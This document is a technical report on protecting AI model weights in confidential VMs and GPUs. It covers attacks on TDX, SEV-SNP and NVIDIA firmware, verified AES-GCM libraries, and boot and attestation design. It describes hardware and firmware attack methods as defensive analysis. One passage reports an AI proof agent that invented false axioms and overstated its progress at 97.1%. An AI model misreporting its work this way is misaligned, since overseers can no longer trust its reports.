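In 2025, Google reviewed version 1.5 of Intel's TDX module, the firmware that manages confidential virtual machines (CVMs), with Intel's help and access to the source code. The module had gained 34,862 lines of code since version 1.0, for features such as moving a running CVM from one server to another. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes one flaw that let the hypervisor take over a CVM completely and four that leaked the module's memory. Intel has fixed all five, and Google found no evidence that anyone had used them against its customers. The review did not cover side channels that reveal memory access patterns.

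AMD's SEV-SNP had a harder year.

XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) describes how a hostile host can attack SEV-SNP during server startup, without physical access. SEV-SNP depends on a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and AMD's security processor has to set it up. The host reroutes traffic inside the chip so that the setup appears to succeed while critical protections are never initialised. The hypervisor can then read and change a CVM's memory or forge valid attestation reports. If the CVM is using a GPU, that memory contains the model weights and session keys.

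Skyfall reads data that a CVM leaves behind in the processor's cache. *SKYFALL* reports that privileged software on the host can recover a guest's state this way, and that AMD assigned the flaw an official vulnerability number. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) notes that Mior and Skyfall both expose data, but only Mior lets the host change memory and forge reports.

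Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret seed from which AMD derives the key that signs SEV-SNP's reports. The seed is stored in the chip, and AMD hashes it repeatedly to produce the key, with more rounds for older firmware. Because hashing can't be reversed, old, buggy firmware can't work out the key of a newer version, but anyone with the seed can compute the keys for all versions. The attack used only software and worked on third-generation EPYC processors, the first with SEV-SNP. Shen and Qin first got their own code running on AMD's security processor through a flaw AMD had disclosed in 2021, then exploited missing write protection on the fuses that store the chip's secrets.

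AMD published a bulletin about the first step. About the second, it replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. That reasoning is weak, because AMD built versioned keys so that a break in old firmware wouldn't matter to customers who check for new firmware, and Shen and Qin's attack removes this protection. A model owner can avoid the attack by refusing to send keys to third-generation EPYC machines.

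### Which routes a verified cipher would close

| Route to the weights | What the attacker needs | Would verified AES-GCM code stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bug or timing leak in the CPU's cipher code | Control of the host | Yes, if the proof covers that kind of flaw |
| Repeated nonce | Control of the host and a driver bug | No, this takes a proof about the driver |
| Queue bookkeeping and call timing | Control of the host | No, but these reveal no weights by themselves |
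| Software break of TDX or SEV-SNP | Control of the host and an unpatched flaw | No |
| Memory interposer | Control of the host and a short visit to the server | No |
| Forged CPU attestation | An extracted signing key, or a rogue CVM with a false measurement | No |
| Break-in to software inside the CVM | A flaw in the inference server or guest system | No |

Vulnerabilities in the GPU's firmware would also remain, and flaws in the PCIe encryption standard would matter on systems that encrypt the link in hardware.

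A verified cipher is more useful than the table suggests. The host can record everything that passes through the bounce buffer, and a serious flaw in the cipher might let it decrypt old recordings from every customer who used that version of the library, without anyone noticing. An interposer, by contrast, works on one server at a time, and somebody has to install it. But none of the attacks that researchers demonstrated in 2025 and 2026 involved the AES-GCM code on the link, and attackers have little reason to start there while other attacks work.

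For a state, the easiest attack depends on whether it can reach the server. If the data centre is on its territory, or it has recruited someone who works there, the hardware it needs costs less than a plane ticket. It could install an interposer, or buy its own server and extract an attestation key from that, unless the owner of the weights checks which machines are requesting the file key. It could then use a forged attestation report to get the file key. The harder part is obtaining the encrypted weight file, which a cooperating operator already has.

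A state without that access has to break into the host first and then find a flaw in TDX or SEV-SNP. The Google review gives a rough idea of the effort. Its five named authors found one complete break in about half a year, but they had Intel's cooperation and an attacker would not. Mior and Fabricked suggest that SEV-SNP may have been easier to break. Even so, it would often be easier to attack the software inside the CVM, or the owner's key server and the people who run it. An inference server has to accept requests from outside, and a flaw there exposes the plaintext weights without the attacker needing to control the host.

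## Verified encryption code on the CPU side

The CPU's half of the link encryption is ordinary software inside the CVM, and the GPU accepts ciphertext from any program as long as the tag is correct. A model owner could therefore replace OpenSSL with verified code without waiting for NVIDIA. Verified AES-GCM has existed for years, and some of it is as fast as the OpenSSL code it was derived from. But none of it uses the newest processor instructions, which give today's OpenSSL much of its speed. Someone would also have to install the verified code underneath a closed library.

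### Four libraries

EverCrypt comes from Project Everest, which Microsoft Research started in 2016 and ran with the French institute Inria and Carnegie Mellon University. Its AES-GCM is x86-64 assembly adapted from OpenSSL's. The proofs use Vale, a language for writing assembly and its proofs together, on top of the prover F★. *Verified Transformations and Hoare Logic* (Bosamiya, Gibson and colleagues, 2021) explains the method. Definitions in F★ describe what each instruction does to the registers, flags and memory. The programmer states what must be true before a procedure runs and what will be true afterwards, and the prover checks that the instructions guarantee the second condition whenever the first is met. The result holds for messages of any length. A separate verified analyser checks that timing doesn't depend on secrets. No other library described here has a machine-checked timing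 result for AES-GCM.

OpenSSL's AES-GCM assembly is hard to verify because it encrypts six blocks at a time and interleaves those instructions with the ones that compute the tag. Bosamiya and colleagues wrote a version with the instructions grouped by purpose and proved it correct. They then used a verified tool to show that the interleaved version reorders those instructions without changing the result. This cut the inner loop from 1,250 lines of code and proof to 450. On an Intel i9-9900K, encrypting 4,096 bytes took 2,486 cycles with the grouped version, 2,474 with the interleaved one and 2,980 with OpenSSL, so interleaving made the verified code almost no faster. *Project Everest*, a 2026 retrospective by Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, still describes the project's AES-GCM as competitive.

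AWS-LC is the library that Amazon Web Services (AWS) maintains for its own applications, and it descends from OpenSSL through Google's BoringSSL. In *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, Boston, Breese and colleagues proved that the library's unmodified AES-256-GCM code, a mix of C and assembly not written with proofs in mind, is correct and memory safe. According to *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (2022), this proof and one for the hash function SHA-384 together took experienced engineers about nine person-months.

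Microsoft is moving parts of SymCrypt, its cryptographic library for Windows and Azure Linux, from C to Rust, whose compiler rules out most memory errors. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) automatically translate the Rust code into Lean, a theorem prover, and prove that it matches the published standard and never aborts. For AES and AES-GCM, AI agents wrote most of the 21,815 lines of proof needed for 3,194 lines of Rust. The specification, which a human has to check, is 205 lines long.

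Microsoft's work on verified AES-GCM code is not finished. Microsoft is replacing the core AES routines and the fast AES-GCM loops in SymCrypt, but the code that joins them into a complete cipher is still experimental. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* lists AES-GCM among the algorithms to come. The proofs released so far cover the hash function SHA-3 and ML-KEM, a post-quantum method of agreeing on keys, so outsiders can't yet rerun the AES-GCM proof.

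libcrux, a Rust library used in Firefox and Signal, is easy to mistake for a fourth option because it is known for verified code. Its AES-GCM has no proof. Lib.rs' *AES-GCM* (2026), the listing for the February release, marks the code "pre-verification", and so does the description on Rust Digger's *libcrux-aead*.

| Library | Proof tool | What the theorem covers | Instructions | Timing proof | Speed on one core |
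|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EverCrypt | Vale and F★ | Correctness and memory safety, any length | AES-NI, PCLMULQDQ, 128-bit AVX | Yes | About 20% faster than OpenSSL's 2021 code on an i9-9900K |
| AWS-LC | SAW | Correctness and memory safety, whole blocks only | AES-NI, PCLMULQDQ, 128-bit AVX | No | About 4 GB/s on AMD Zen 3, judging by BoringSSL's matching code |
| SymCrypt in Rust | Lean | Correctness and no aborts | AES-NI, PCLMULQDQ | No | Roughly two thirds to three quarters of OpenSSL's |
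| libcrux | None for AES-GCM | Nothing | AES-NI | No | 6 to 12 times slower than SymCrypt |

AES-NI instructions perform AES rounds in hardware, and PCLMULQDQ does the multiplication used to compute the GCM tag. Ho and colleagues measured the last two rows on a Skylake Xeon. Their Rust code reached about 89% of the speed of SymCrypt's C version, while OpenSSL and the Everest code were 20 to 40% faster than the C version.

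### One proof from start to finish

The AWS-LC proof is the most useful to follow because its top-level theorem covers EVP_EncryptUpdate, a function with the same name and purpose as the OpenSSL function that CUDA calls.

Boston and colleagues wrote the specification in Cryptol, a language for describing cryptographic algorithms. The encryption part is five lines long. For each input byte, it uses the byte's position to find its block and its place in the block. Counting from zero, byte 35 is byte 3 of block 2, because 35 = 2 × 16 + 3. The specification then encrypts the nonce and block number with AES and XORs the matching byte of the result with the input byte. A program that worked this way would be very slow, because it would run AES again for every byte, but a reader can compare the specification with the standard.

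In the real code, a program calls a C function, which follows a pointer to the AES-GCM routines. Those routines call assembly that a Perl script generated.

The Software Analysis Workbench (SAW), a tool from the company Galois, connects the two. It runs the compiled C and the assembly on symbols instead of numbers, with the key and the input bytes *p*₀, *p*₁ and so on treated as unknowns. When an instruction combines two registers, SAW stores a formula for the result. By the end, every output byte is a formula in the key, nonce and input. SAW also checks every memory access, so a completed run shows that the code stayed inside its buffers.

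SAW then has to show that each formula equals the one from the specification for all possible values. Automatic solvers couldn't do this alone, because the optimised code computes things in an order that hides the structure of the algorithm. The team wrote rules that rewrite the formulas into more similar forms, which let the solvers finish the proof. The whole AES-GCM proof is fewer than 1,000 lines long.

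The original proof ran on fixed message lengths, which the team chose to exercise every branch. In the public repository, AWS now lists a proof for loops of any length, along with what the proof leaves out:

- SAW doesn't check that the argument about loops is free of circular reasoning.
- The tag calculation matches a specification of an optimised form of GCM. Nobody has proved in the same framework that this form agrees with the standard.
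- The theorem covers only whole 16-byte blocks, 12-byte nonces and 16-byte tags, without extra authenticated data.
- The proof ran on code from version 10 of the Clang compiler. A copy from another compiler is covered only if it behaves identically.

The link probably fits most of these limits. The large pieces in which CUDA copies weights are probably whole blocks, and NVIDIA's nonces are 12 bytes long. The theorem wouldn't cover small or odd-sized copies, and it isn't public whether CUDA authenticates extra data alongside each piece.

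All these proofs also depend on a model of what each processor instruction does, and a mistake in that model could allow a false theorem to be proved. AWS reduces this risk in its newer proofs by running random inputs through both the model and real processors. The theorems take the key and nonce as given, so they don't rule out an attacker knowing the key or the driver repeating a nonce. They also don't show that AES is a strong cipher, and the evidence for that is decades of failed attacks.

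The proof's assumption about memory fits the CPU-GPU link worst. SAW's set-up allocates an output buffer that only the function under test can change, so the theorem wouldn't apply if CUDA encrypts straight into the bounce buffer, as it probably does. Encrypting into private memory and then copying the finished ciphertext out would fix this, but it requires an extra copy.

### The missing proof for wide instructions

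An AES-NI instruction works on one 16-byte block. A later extension, VAES, works on two or four blocks at once in 256-bit or 512-bit registers, and VPCLMULQDQ does the same for the multiplication used to compute the authentication tag. The 512-bit versions are part of the AVX-512 family. The OpenSSL source file in libreCMC's *cipher aes gcm hw vaes avx512* has a separate AES-GCM code path for them.

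According to BoringSSL's *Add VAES + AVX2 optimized AES-GCM*, BoringSSL's older code encrypted 3,955 MB/s on one core of an AMD Zen 3 server processor, and a version with 256-bit VAES was about 80 to 85% faster on long messages. BoringSSL's *Add VAES and VPCLMULQDQ accelerated AES-GCM* adds a 512-bit version for newer chips.

None of the verified implementations uses VAES. EverCrypt's code works in 128-bit registers, AWS explicitly excludes AVX-512, and Ho and colleagues have models of 133 operations but none for VAES or AVX-512. Every CPU that supports TDX or SEV-SNP has VAES, and on these CPUs AWS-LC would normally pick its newest code path, which its proof doesn't cover. To run the verified code, the owner would have to hide the newer instructions from the library, which OpenSSL and its descendants allow through an environment variable.

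Asad and Grunseid's measurements can be used to estimate how much longer encryption takes without wide instructions. Their link ran at 9.6 GB/s, so transferring 1,000 GB would take 104 seconds. OpenSSL used about 77% of one core, or 80 of those seconds, which leaves 24 seconds for everything else. EverCrypt takes 2,474 cycles to encrypt 4,096 bytes, or about 5 GB/s on a 3 GHz core, so it would need 200 seconds to encrypt the same data. SymCrypt's Rust code runs at about 70% of that speed and would need 286 seconds.

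| Cipher on the CPU | Encryption, one core | Link speed | 1 TB over one link | 1 TB over eight links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL with AVX-512 | 12.5 GB/s | 9.6 GB/s | 104 s | 13 s |
| EverCrypt | 5 GB/s | 4.5 GB/s | 224 s | 28 s |
| SymCrypt in Rust | 3.5 GB/s | 3.2 GB/s | 310 s | 39 s |

These estimates are probably pessimistic because they assume that one core does all the encryption for each link and that no other work overlaps with it. When Yin and Wang turned off just the widest vector instructions in OpenSSL, they lost only 3.4%. A loader that spreads its copies over several CUDA contexts also uses several cores, so a slower cipher mainly requires more cores. Feeding one B300 at 34 GB/s would take about three cores with OpenSSL and seven with EverCrypt, and a large server can easily spare that many.

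Either way, a terabyte model on eight GPUs would start less than half a minute later. That delay matters little unless the system constantly swaps weights.

### Proofs written by language models

The missing proof looks like a modest project. A wide VAES instruction performs the same AES round on several separate blocks, so its model would mostly repeat an existing one. Biggers (2024), in *crypto*, has already contributed fast AVX-512 code for AES-GCM to the Linux kernel, in an assembly file of about 1,200 lines, and reports performance gains of up to 162%.

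Language models have also made proofs much faster and cheaper. Ho and colleagues needed about six months to verify one layer of ML-KEM at the start of their project. An agent now takes about a week to formalise, implement and verify a whole new algorithm, and human review takes a few more days. They estimate the cost at a few dollars per line of Rust, which would be around $10,000 for AES-GCM.

AWS's *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes a HOL Light proof of code for XTS, the AES mode that AWS uses on stored data. The proof covers the machine code, so it doesn't depend on a compiler. The code is for Arm processors and XTS has no authentication tag, but AWS has also specified the x86-64 AES instructions and intends to reuse the proof's lemmas for other modes.

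AI-written proofs still need careful reading, because an agent can add a false assumption or weaken the statement it has to prove, and Lean's checker will accept the result. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) argues that AI output can't compromise soundness because Lean's small core program checks every proof. This is true of the proofs, but the program doesn't check whether the assumptions are true or whether the statement is the intended one.

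In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to verify Curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve library. An early version of the system reported that it had finished 97.1% of the work. An audit found 11 proofs that rested on axioms the agent had made up, and all but one of those were false for some inputs. The prompt included an instruction not to invent axioms, but nothing enforced it. Sun and colleagues then built automatic checks that reject any new axiom or altered specification. With these checks, the system wrote the internal specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours for $467, while the library's developers had needed three people for five months.

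Anyone who buys a machine-written proof of AES-GCM should read the theorem and the list of axioms. The proof checker can verify the other 20,000 lines.

### Fitting verified code under CUDA

The simplest way to use verified code on the CPU side is through OpenSSL. OpenSSL 3 gets its algorithms from plug-in modules called providers, and a configuration file sets which provider supplies AES-GCM. SymCrypt already works as an OpenSSL provider on Azure Linux, so once Microsoft ships the verified Rust code, an owner could install it without changing CUDA. For EverCrypt or AWS-LC, somebody would first have to write a wrapper that lets the code work as a provider.

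The alternative is to load a replacement library ahead of OpenSSL so that it receives CUDA's calls. Tan et al. and Gu et al. both did this in their experiments on an H100. The replacement has to handle only the few functions that CUDA uses and can pass everything else to the real OpenSSL. It could also record nonces and refuse repeats.

Both routes would fail if NVIDIA built a private copy of OpenSSL into its library (static linking). It doesn't appear to have done so thus far, since otherwise the H100 experiments would not have worked and NVIDIA's advice to install OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer would be pointless. But NVIDIA hasn't promised to keep OpenSSL separate, and any driver update could change this.

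The provider route could also fail on newer drivers, where CUDA reaches OpenSSL through an NVIDIA component. That component could request a particular provider by name, or use its own OpenSSL configuration instead of the system's. A quick test is to add a counter to the verified provider and load a 70 GB model. The counter should reach about 135,000. If it stays at zero, the weights are still going through the old code.

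Rebuilding NVIDIA's open kernel module is harder and achieves less. The kernel driver encrypts its own commands and the memory pages that it moves automatically, but weights sent with cudaMemcpy don't pass through it. NVIDIA also requires the module to come from the same release as the closed CUDA library and the GPU firmware, so the owner would have to repeat the work for each update. The rebuild may be avoidable, because the module uses the Linux kernel's cryptography interface for AES-GCM. A verified implementation registered there with a higher priority could take over, as long as the module requests AES-GCM in general rather than a specific implementation.

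| Route | Covers weights sent by cudaMemcpy? | What has to be built | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL provider | Yes, if CUDA follows the system's settings | A wrapper, except for SymCrypt | A fixed choice of provider, or static linking |
| Replacement library loaded first | Yes, as experiments on the H100 showed | A small library with CUDA's few functions | Static linking, or a change in the functions CUDA calls |
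| Kernel cryptography interface or rebuilt module | No | A kernel version of the cipher | Each new driver release |

NVIDIA's operations guide discusses only OpenSSL, so a customer whose transfers fail with verified code would probably have to reproduce the fault with OpenSSL before getting help. A cloud provider with thousands of GPUs may care more about easy support than about the proof.

Attestation doesn't prevent the CVM from using a verified library. The GPU's report probably doesn't cover even the kernel module, so it is unlikely to reflect which copy of OpenSSL the CVM uses, and it can't show that the verified library is in use. The CPU's report can, if the CVM's measurements cover the disk image that contains the library. The owner builds the image, computes the expected measurement, and sets the key server to release the file key only to a CVM that matches. If the measurement covers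 only the boot firmware, the operator could put the old library back unnoticed.

### What past OpenSSL defects looked like

OpenSSL disclosed two defects in July 2022 that proofs would have caught. The more serious one, CVE-2022-2274, appeared in version 3.0.4 and affected RSA on CPUs with certain AVX-512 instructions. When a server used a 2048-bit private key, the code computed a wrong answer and wrote past the end of a buffer, which might have let an attacker run programs on the server. The error was in the C code around the assembly, which passed a length in bits to a helper function that expected a length in 64-bit words, so the helper processed 1,024 words instead of 16.

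A memory-safety proof of the C and assembly together, like the one for AWS-LC, rules out this kind of mistake, which a proof of the assembly alone would have missed. This matters for EverCrypt because Ho and colleagues note that projects adopting it have commonly kept their own unverified code for choosing between implementations. A wrapper that turns EverCrypt into an OpenSSL provider would add more such code.

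CVE-2022-2097 was a bug in OpenSSL's assembly code for AES-OCB, another mode that both encrypts and authenticates. On 32-bit x86 processors, the code sometimes failed to encrypt 16 bytes, so the output contained whatever had been in that memory before. If a program encrypted a buffer in place, those bytes were plaintext. A proof of functional correctness rules out skipped blocks because it covers every input of every length.

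In 2013, a faster version of AES-GCM's tag calculation went into OpenSSL's development code and passed all the tests. Two cryptographers then noticed that an attacker could use it to forge messages, and the code never reached a release. A miscalculated tag can make honest messages fail their check. It can also give an attacker what is needed to forge others, because the tag is a polynomial in the secret value *H*.

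### Whether mature code needs a proof

Someone responsible for a real deployment might take these examples as evidence that verification isn't worth the effort. Neither of the 2022 defects was in AES-GCM, and reviewers caught the 2013 one before release. Bosamiya and colleagues say that AES-GCM encrypts 91% of secure web traffic, so an error in it would break connections worldwide within hours. OpenSSL's code has been tested by this traffic for more than a decade.

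Most functional errors in the CPU's encryption code would also be noticed long before they helped a thief, because OpenSSL encrypts the weights and NVIDIA's circuit decrypts them, so two independent implementations have to agree on every piece. A 70 GB file has about 4.4 billion blocks, so an arithmetic error that affected one block in four billion would occur about once per load, usually causing a failed tag check that stops the transfer.

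This is a good argument, and a verified cipher would probably rarely prevent harm, but the argument is weaker for three kinds of code.

The first is new code. The AVX-512 path is much younger than the AES-NI code that has carried most web traffic, and NVIDIA's advice steers customers towards it. Rare errors also matter more at scale. AWS (2024) gave this as a reason to verify its elliptic-curve code, because at 50 million secure connections per second, customers would notice even a very rare mistake.

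Decryption code on the CPU must also reject tampered data, and working correctly with unaltered data doesn't show that it does. Ho and colleagues found a bug that ordinary use would never have revealed in Rust code for FrodoKEM, a post-quantum scheme. A function that checks whether two arrays are equal shifted a number by 8 bits instead of 16. It still recognized equal arrays, but it could also report two long arrays as equal when they differed almost everywhere. A similar mistake in the code that compares GCM tags would let the host pass altered GPU data to the CVM, while every normal transfer would still succeed.

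Bugs can also occur in the code around the cipher. In October 2023, OpenSSL disclosed that versions 3.0 and 3.1 could apply the nonce length a program had set too late, cutting off the end of a long nonce (CVE-2023-5363). If the missing part contained the counter, nonces could repeat. Programs that used the standard 12-byte nonce, as NVIDIA does, were unaffected. The AES instructions were correct, and if both ends used OpenSSL, they would have used the same shortened nonce.

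A receiver that checks tags also cannot detect timing leaks or stray writes into shared memory. So the most valuable proofs for the CPU-GPU link are of memory safety, secret-independent timing and the rejection of bad tags, for the decryption code as well as the encryption code. EverCrypt comes closest to having all three. An owner who can accept a slower load could use it now, with a wrapper short enough to review by hand.

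## Firmware and encryption hardware on the GPU side

The owner of a model can change the cipher in the CVM, but nobody outside NVIDIA can change it on the GPU. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and its AES circuits are built into the chip.

### The engines that do the security work

Three small controllers and the copy engines do this work on an H100. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the signature on the firmware that follows.

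| Engine | Main job | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| FSP | Starts the chain of signature checks | Verifies signatures |
| GSP | Takes part in the SPDM handshake and manages the GPU | AES hardware, encrypts and decrypts |
| SEC2 | Checks signed commands and clears freed memory | Decrypts and verifies only |
| Copy engines | Move bulk data, including weights | AES hardware, encrypts and decrypts |

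It isn't clear which controller signs the attestation report. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA named the FSP in a 2023 talk but SEC2 in its patents. They argue that the difference doesn't affect security, because both controllers are inside the trusted boundary. That is fair for a customer who trusts all of NVIDIA's firmware, but someone planning a proof would still need to know which code uses the GPU's identity key.

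### How the GPU boots

Each stage of the boot checks NVIDIA's signature on the next stage before letting it run. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller* lists the order as FSP, GSP and SEC2, with a separate security chip first on some boards. On those boards, both that chip and the FSP's own read-only memory (ROM) check the FSP's firmware.

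The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the part that involves the driver, and Gu and colleagues fill in some of the steps inside the GPU:

1. The FSP starts from its ROM as soon as the GPU has power. The driver waits until it is ready.
2. The driver loads the next firmware image, called the FMC, into shared memory. It sends the FSP the image's address and SHA-384 hash, along with an RSA public key and signature.
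3. The FSP copies the image into the GPU, checks the signature and starts the FMC on the GSP.
4. The FMC copies in GSP-RM, the large firmware that manages the GPU, checks it and starts it.
5. The GSP starts SEC2, by a process hidden inside the chip.

The host can write to the shared memory that holds these images. If the FSP checked an image there before copying it, the host could swap the image between the two steps.

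The driver also supplies the public key, so the FSP needs an independent way to check that the key belongs to NVIDIA. Otherwise anyone could sign firmware with their own key. Chips usually store a hash of the correct key for this purpose, either in ROM or in fuses, tiny links that the manufacturer burns to store a value permanently.

NVIDIA's open kernel module and Nova, a newer Linux driver written in Rust, are both open source, but they still pass the FSP a closed firmware image signed by NVIDIA. If Nova's developers wrote their own GSP firmware, the GPU would not run it.

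### What attestation leaves out

The owner can use attestation to check which firmware the GPU loaded. The GPU derives its signing key by mixing a secret stored in its fuses with hashes of the firmware, so altered firmware gets a different key. NVIDIA also supplies the reference hashes that the verifier checks the attestation report against.

If NVIDIA ships firmware with a buffer overflow, the reference hash is the hash of the faulty version, and the attestation check passes. The check may keep passing after someone exploits the flaw, because a hash taken when the firmware loads doesn't reflect later changes in memory. Attestation is still useful once a flaw is public, since the owner can refuse to send keys to GPUs running the old version.

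### Attacks on a mining card with the A100's chip

The CMP 170HX, a card NVIDIA launched in 2021 for mining cryptocurrency, shows how signed firmware can fail. It has the same chip as the A100, the data-centre GPU before the H100, but NVIDIA disabled most of the card's speed and memory. In June 2026, Jon Pry of Arizona State University published a way to restore much of both with software alone.

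KOCPC's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026) describes an attack on the CMP 170HX. One of the card's security controllers runs an NVIDIA-signed bootloader, which uses DMA to copy a signature from the host's memory. The host supplies the length of the copy, and the bootloader doesn't check that it fits in the buffer. A copy that is too long overwrites the memory past the buffer's end.

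Programs often catch overflows with a canary, a value stored on the stack near a function's return address. Before returning, the function compares the canary with a reference copy. On this controller, the same overflow could also overwrite the reference copy. Pry overwrote the canary, the reference copy and the return address with one value, so the comparison passed and the function jumped to an address Pry had chosen. This gave Pry the controller's highest privilege level and control of the registers that override the chip's fuses.

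Krohn (2026), in the September conference talk *FACEB13D exploit*, describes unlocking the same card through an overflow in the same kind of boot code. NVIDIA had shipped production and debug versions of each piece of firmware, encrypted under different keys. The encryption used AES in ECB mode, which has no nonce, so the zeros that filled the end of each debug block showed up as a repeating pattern. That gave the group a plaintext and its ciphertext, which they could use to test guesses at the key. The debug key turned out to be a rearrangement of a well-known constant that begins 0123456789ABCDEF. Proving NVIDIA's AES hardware correct would not have prevented this.

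The overflow can't carry over to the H100 unchanged. The attack exploits Booter, a program that SEC2 runs to load GSP-RM on the A100's generation of GPUs. According to the Linux documentation, Hopper's boot sequence has no Booter and doesn't use SEC2 to load GSP-RM. Hopper's controllers also use the RISC-V architecture instead of Falcon, NVIDIA's older design. KOCPC warns that a hostile host might break confidential computing on the H100 in the same way, but the attack it describes was on the mining card.

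The H100's FMC could still contain a similar mistake. It also copies firmware from host-writable memory, and it uses size data prepared by the driver to decide how much GPU memory to set aside. If it doesn't check those sizes, the host might be able to cause an overflow. NVIDIA can check this in the source code, but outsiders would have to reverse-engineer the binary.

In November 2026, Kate's *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* described a physical attack on the same chip. Someone holding the card can burn fuses of their choice by briefly disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment. A burned fuse can't be restored, so in a secure design burning fuses would only add restrictions, but burning some of this chip's fuses removes them. Kate told NVIDIA before publishing and credits another researcher with finding the flaw independently.

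The H100 stores its identity key in fuses, so attacks on its fuses deserve attention. But burning a fuse is different from reading a secret out of one, and Kate's work covers only the older chip. *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?*, a summary of a 2025 Black Hat talk by NVIDIA engineers, lists glitch protections among the features of the company's RISC-V controllers. NVIDIA's threat model covers "basic" physical attacks but not sophisticated ones, and it isn't clear which kind the company would consider a voltage glitch.

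Firmware exploits have also reached newer consumer cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* reported in October 2026 that modders had removed a limit on the speed of AI calculations. They wanted more performance from cards they owned, which is a very different goal from reading another customer's weights.

### What NVIDIA has proved about its firmware

NVIDIA began trying to rule out this kind of bug before the H100 existed. *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*, a case study by AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, covers the work up to 2022. In late 2018, a small NVIDIA team converted most of two C programs to SPARK in three months. One was a root of trust for code on several other security processors, and the other resized protected regions of memory. By mid-2022, more than fifty NVIDIA developers had trained in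 SPARK, and the company was using it in many parts of its GPU firmware and in portions of its boot ROMs.

The proofs vary in strength. The most common kind shows that a program has no run-time errors, as in the SPDM responder. James Xu, who managed GPU software security at NVIDIA, estimated that about 70% of common vulnerabilities can't occur in SPARK code. NVIDIA also proved that some root-of-trust programs conform to a specification. A separate team needed this stronger proof for an isolation kernel, a small operating system that keeps programs on the same controller separate.

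It is unclear how much of that kernel NVIDIA verified. The Black Hat summary describes the whole kernel as formally verified. AdaCore's older case study mentions only "formally verified components", which is the safer description.

AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025) covers a talk by the same NVIDIA engineers at DEF CON, another security conference. Adam Zabrocki and Marko Mitic said that each NVIDIA chipset has 10 to 40 RISC-V controllers and that the company had shipped more than a billion of them by 2024. NVIDIA proves selected modules and leaves the rest in other languages. When SPARK code calls a C or assembly routine, the prover checks that the call meets the routine's stated requirements, but NVIDIA has to test whether the routine then does what it should.

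This matters for bugs like the one Pry found. A program starts a DMA copy by writing to hardware registers, and ordinary analysis tools don't recognise those writes as a memory copy. A SPARK programmer can wrap the writes in a routine and state the requirement that the length must not exceed the buffer size. The prover then rejects any caller that passes on an unchecked length from the host. If the programmer leaves the requirement out, the proof can succeed even though the overflow remains.

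A proof about the firmware can show that it gives the AES hardware a key, a nonce and a valid address, but the proof has to assume that the hardware computes AES.

None of these accounts mentions the H100, but the dates fit, and an NVIDIA team that writes SPARK works on secure boot, so some of the H100's boot code probably has such proofs. GSP-RM is a less likely candidate because NVIDIA mostly chose small programs for SPARK. Except for the SPDM responder, whose source is public, AdaCore describes the results but not the specifications, so outsiders can't tell which properties the proofs cover. NVIDIA could resolve this by publishing the specifications and proofs, along with a way to rebuild the firmware and compare its hash with the one in the attestation report.

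### Bugs in open roots of trust

Open-source designs show which problems remain after a project has dealt with memory errors. OpenTitan is a security chip that ships in Chromebooks. Caliptra is a root of trust that manufacturers build into data-centre chips, and its firmware is written in Rust. Both projects publish their circuit designs and firmware.

In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search these two designs and a third open project, OpenPRoT, for security bugs. The agents found 64 previously unknown bugs, and each project's maintainers confirmed the findings.

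In one earlier Caliptra flaw, the firmware accepted certain commands without checking the caller's privilege level or the memory address the caller supplied, so an unprivileged caller could read or write arbitrary memory by DMA. Like the mode-switch attack on SPDM, this flaw involved no memory error. Of 34 known Caliptra bugs that MacDonald and colleagues studied, 15 were failures to check permissions, identities or signatures, or cases where data could change after it was checked but before it was used. Ruling out such bugs requires a specification of who may do what.

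The best model found 17 of the 34 known bugs, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a design is sound. Anyone can repeat the scan on OpenTitan or Caliptra, but only NVIDIA can run it on the H100's source code and circuit designs. Finding bugs quickly matters because a manufacturer can't repair a boot ROM or an AES circuit in chips it has already sold.

OpenTitan and Caliptra could do the kind of work the FSP does, but neither is built to replace a copy engine, which has to decrypt tens of gigabytes per second.

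### Verifying an AES circuit

Engineers describe a circuit in a hardware language as registers, which hold bits, and the logic between them. To verify the circuit, a tool turns it and a second description that follows the AES standard into formulas, then checks that the two agree for every input. The AWS-LC proof uses a similar method.

The formula for all of AES-256 is too tangled to solve at once, so the proof divides the cipher into its 14 rounds and each round into steps:

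- The S-box replaces each byte with another. Designers often build it from arithmetic on 4-bit numbers to save space, which makes it look nothing like the table in the standard. It has only 256 possible inputs, so the tool can check them all.
- Another step mixes the bytes of each column using only exclusive-or. A circuit of that kind is fully determined by how it treats each input bit alone, so 32 checks cover a 32-bit column.
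- The remaining steps move bytes around and combine them with the round key, which is easy to check.

GCM also needs a multiplier for 128-bit values to compute the tag. Because addition in GCM's field is exclusive-or, the products of inputs with a single bit set determine all the others. Once the tool has established that the circuit has this structure, it only has to check those 128 × 128, or 16,384, products.

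The logic around the cipher needs its own proof that the engine uses the right key for each channel, advances the nonce after each message and never mixes data from two transfers. The proof also has to cover how the engine handles a wrong tag. A 517 KB piece may be too big to hold back until the engine has read all of it, in which case the engine writes plaintext into GPU memory before it has checked the tag. The proof would then have to show that no program can use the data until the check has passed.

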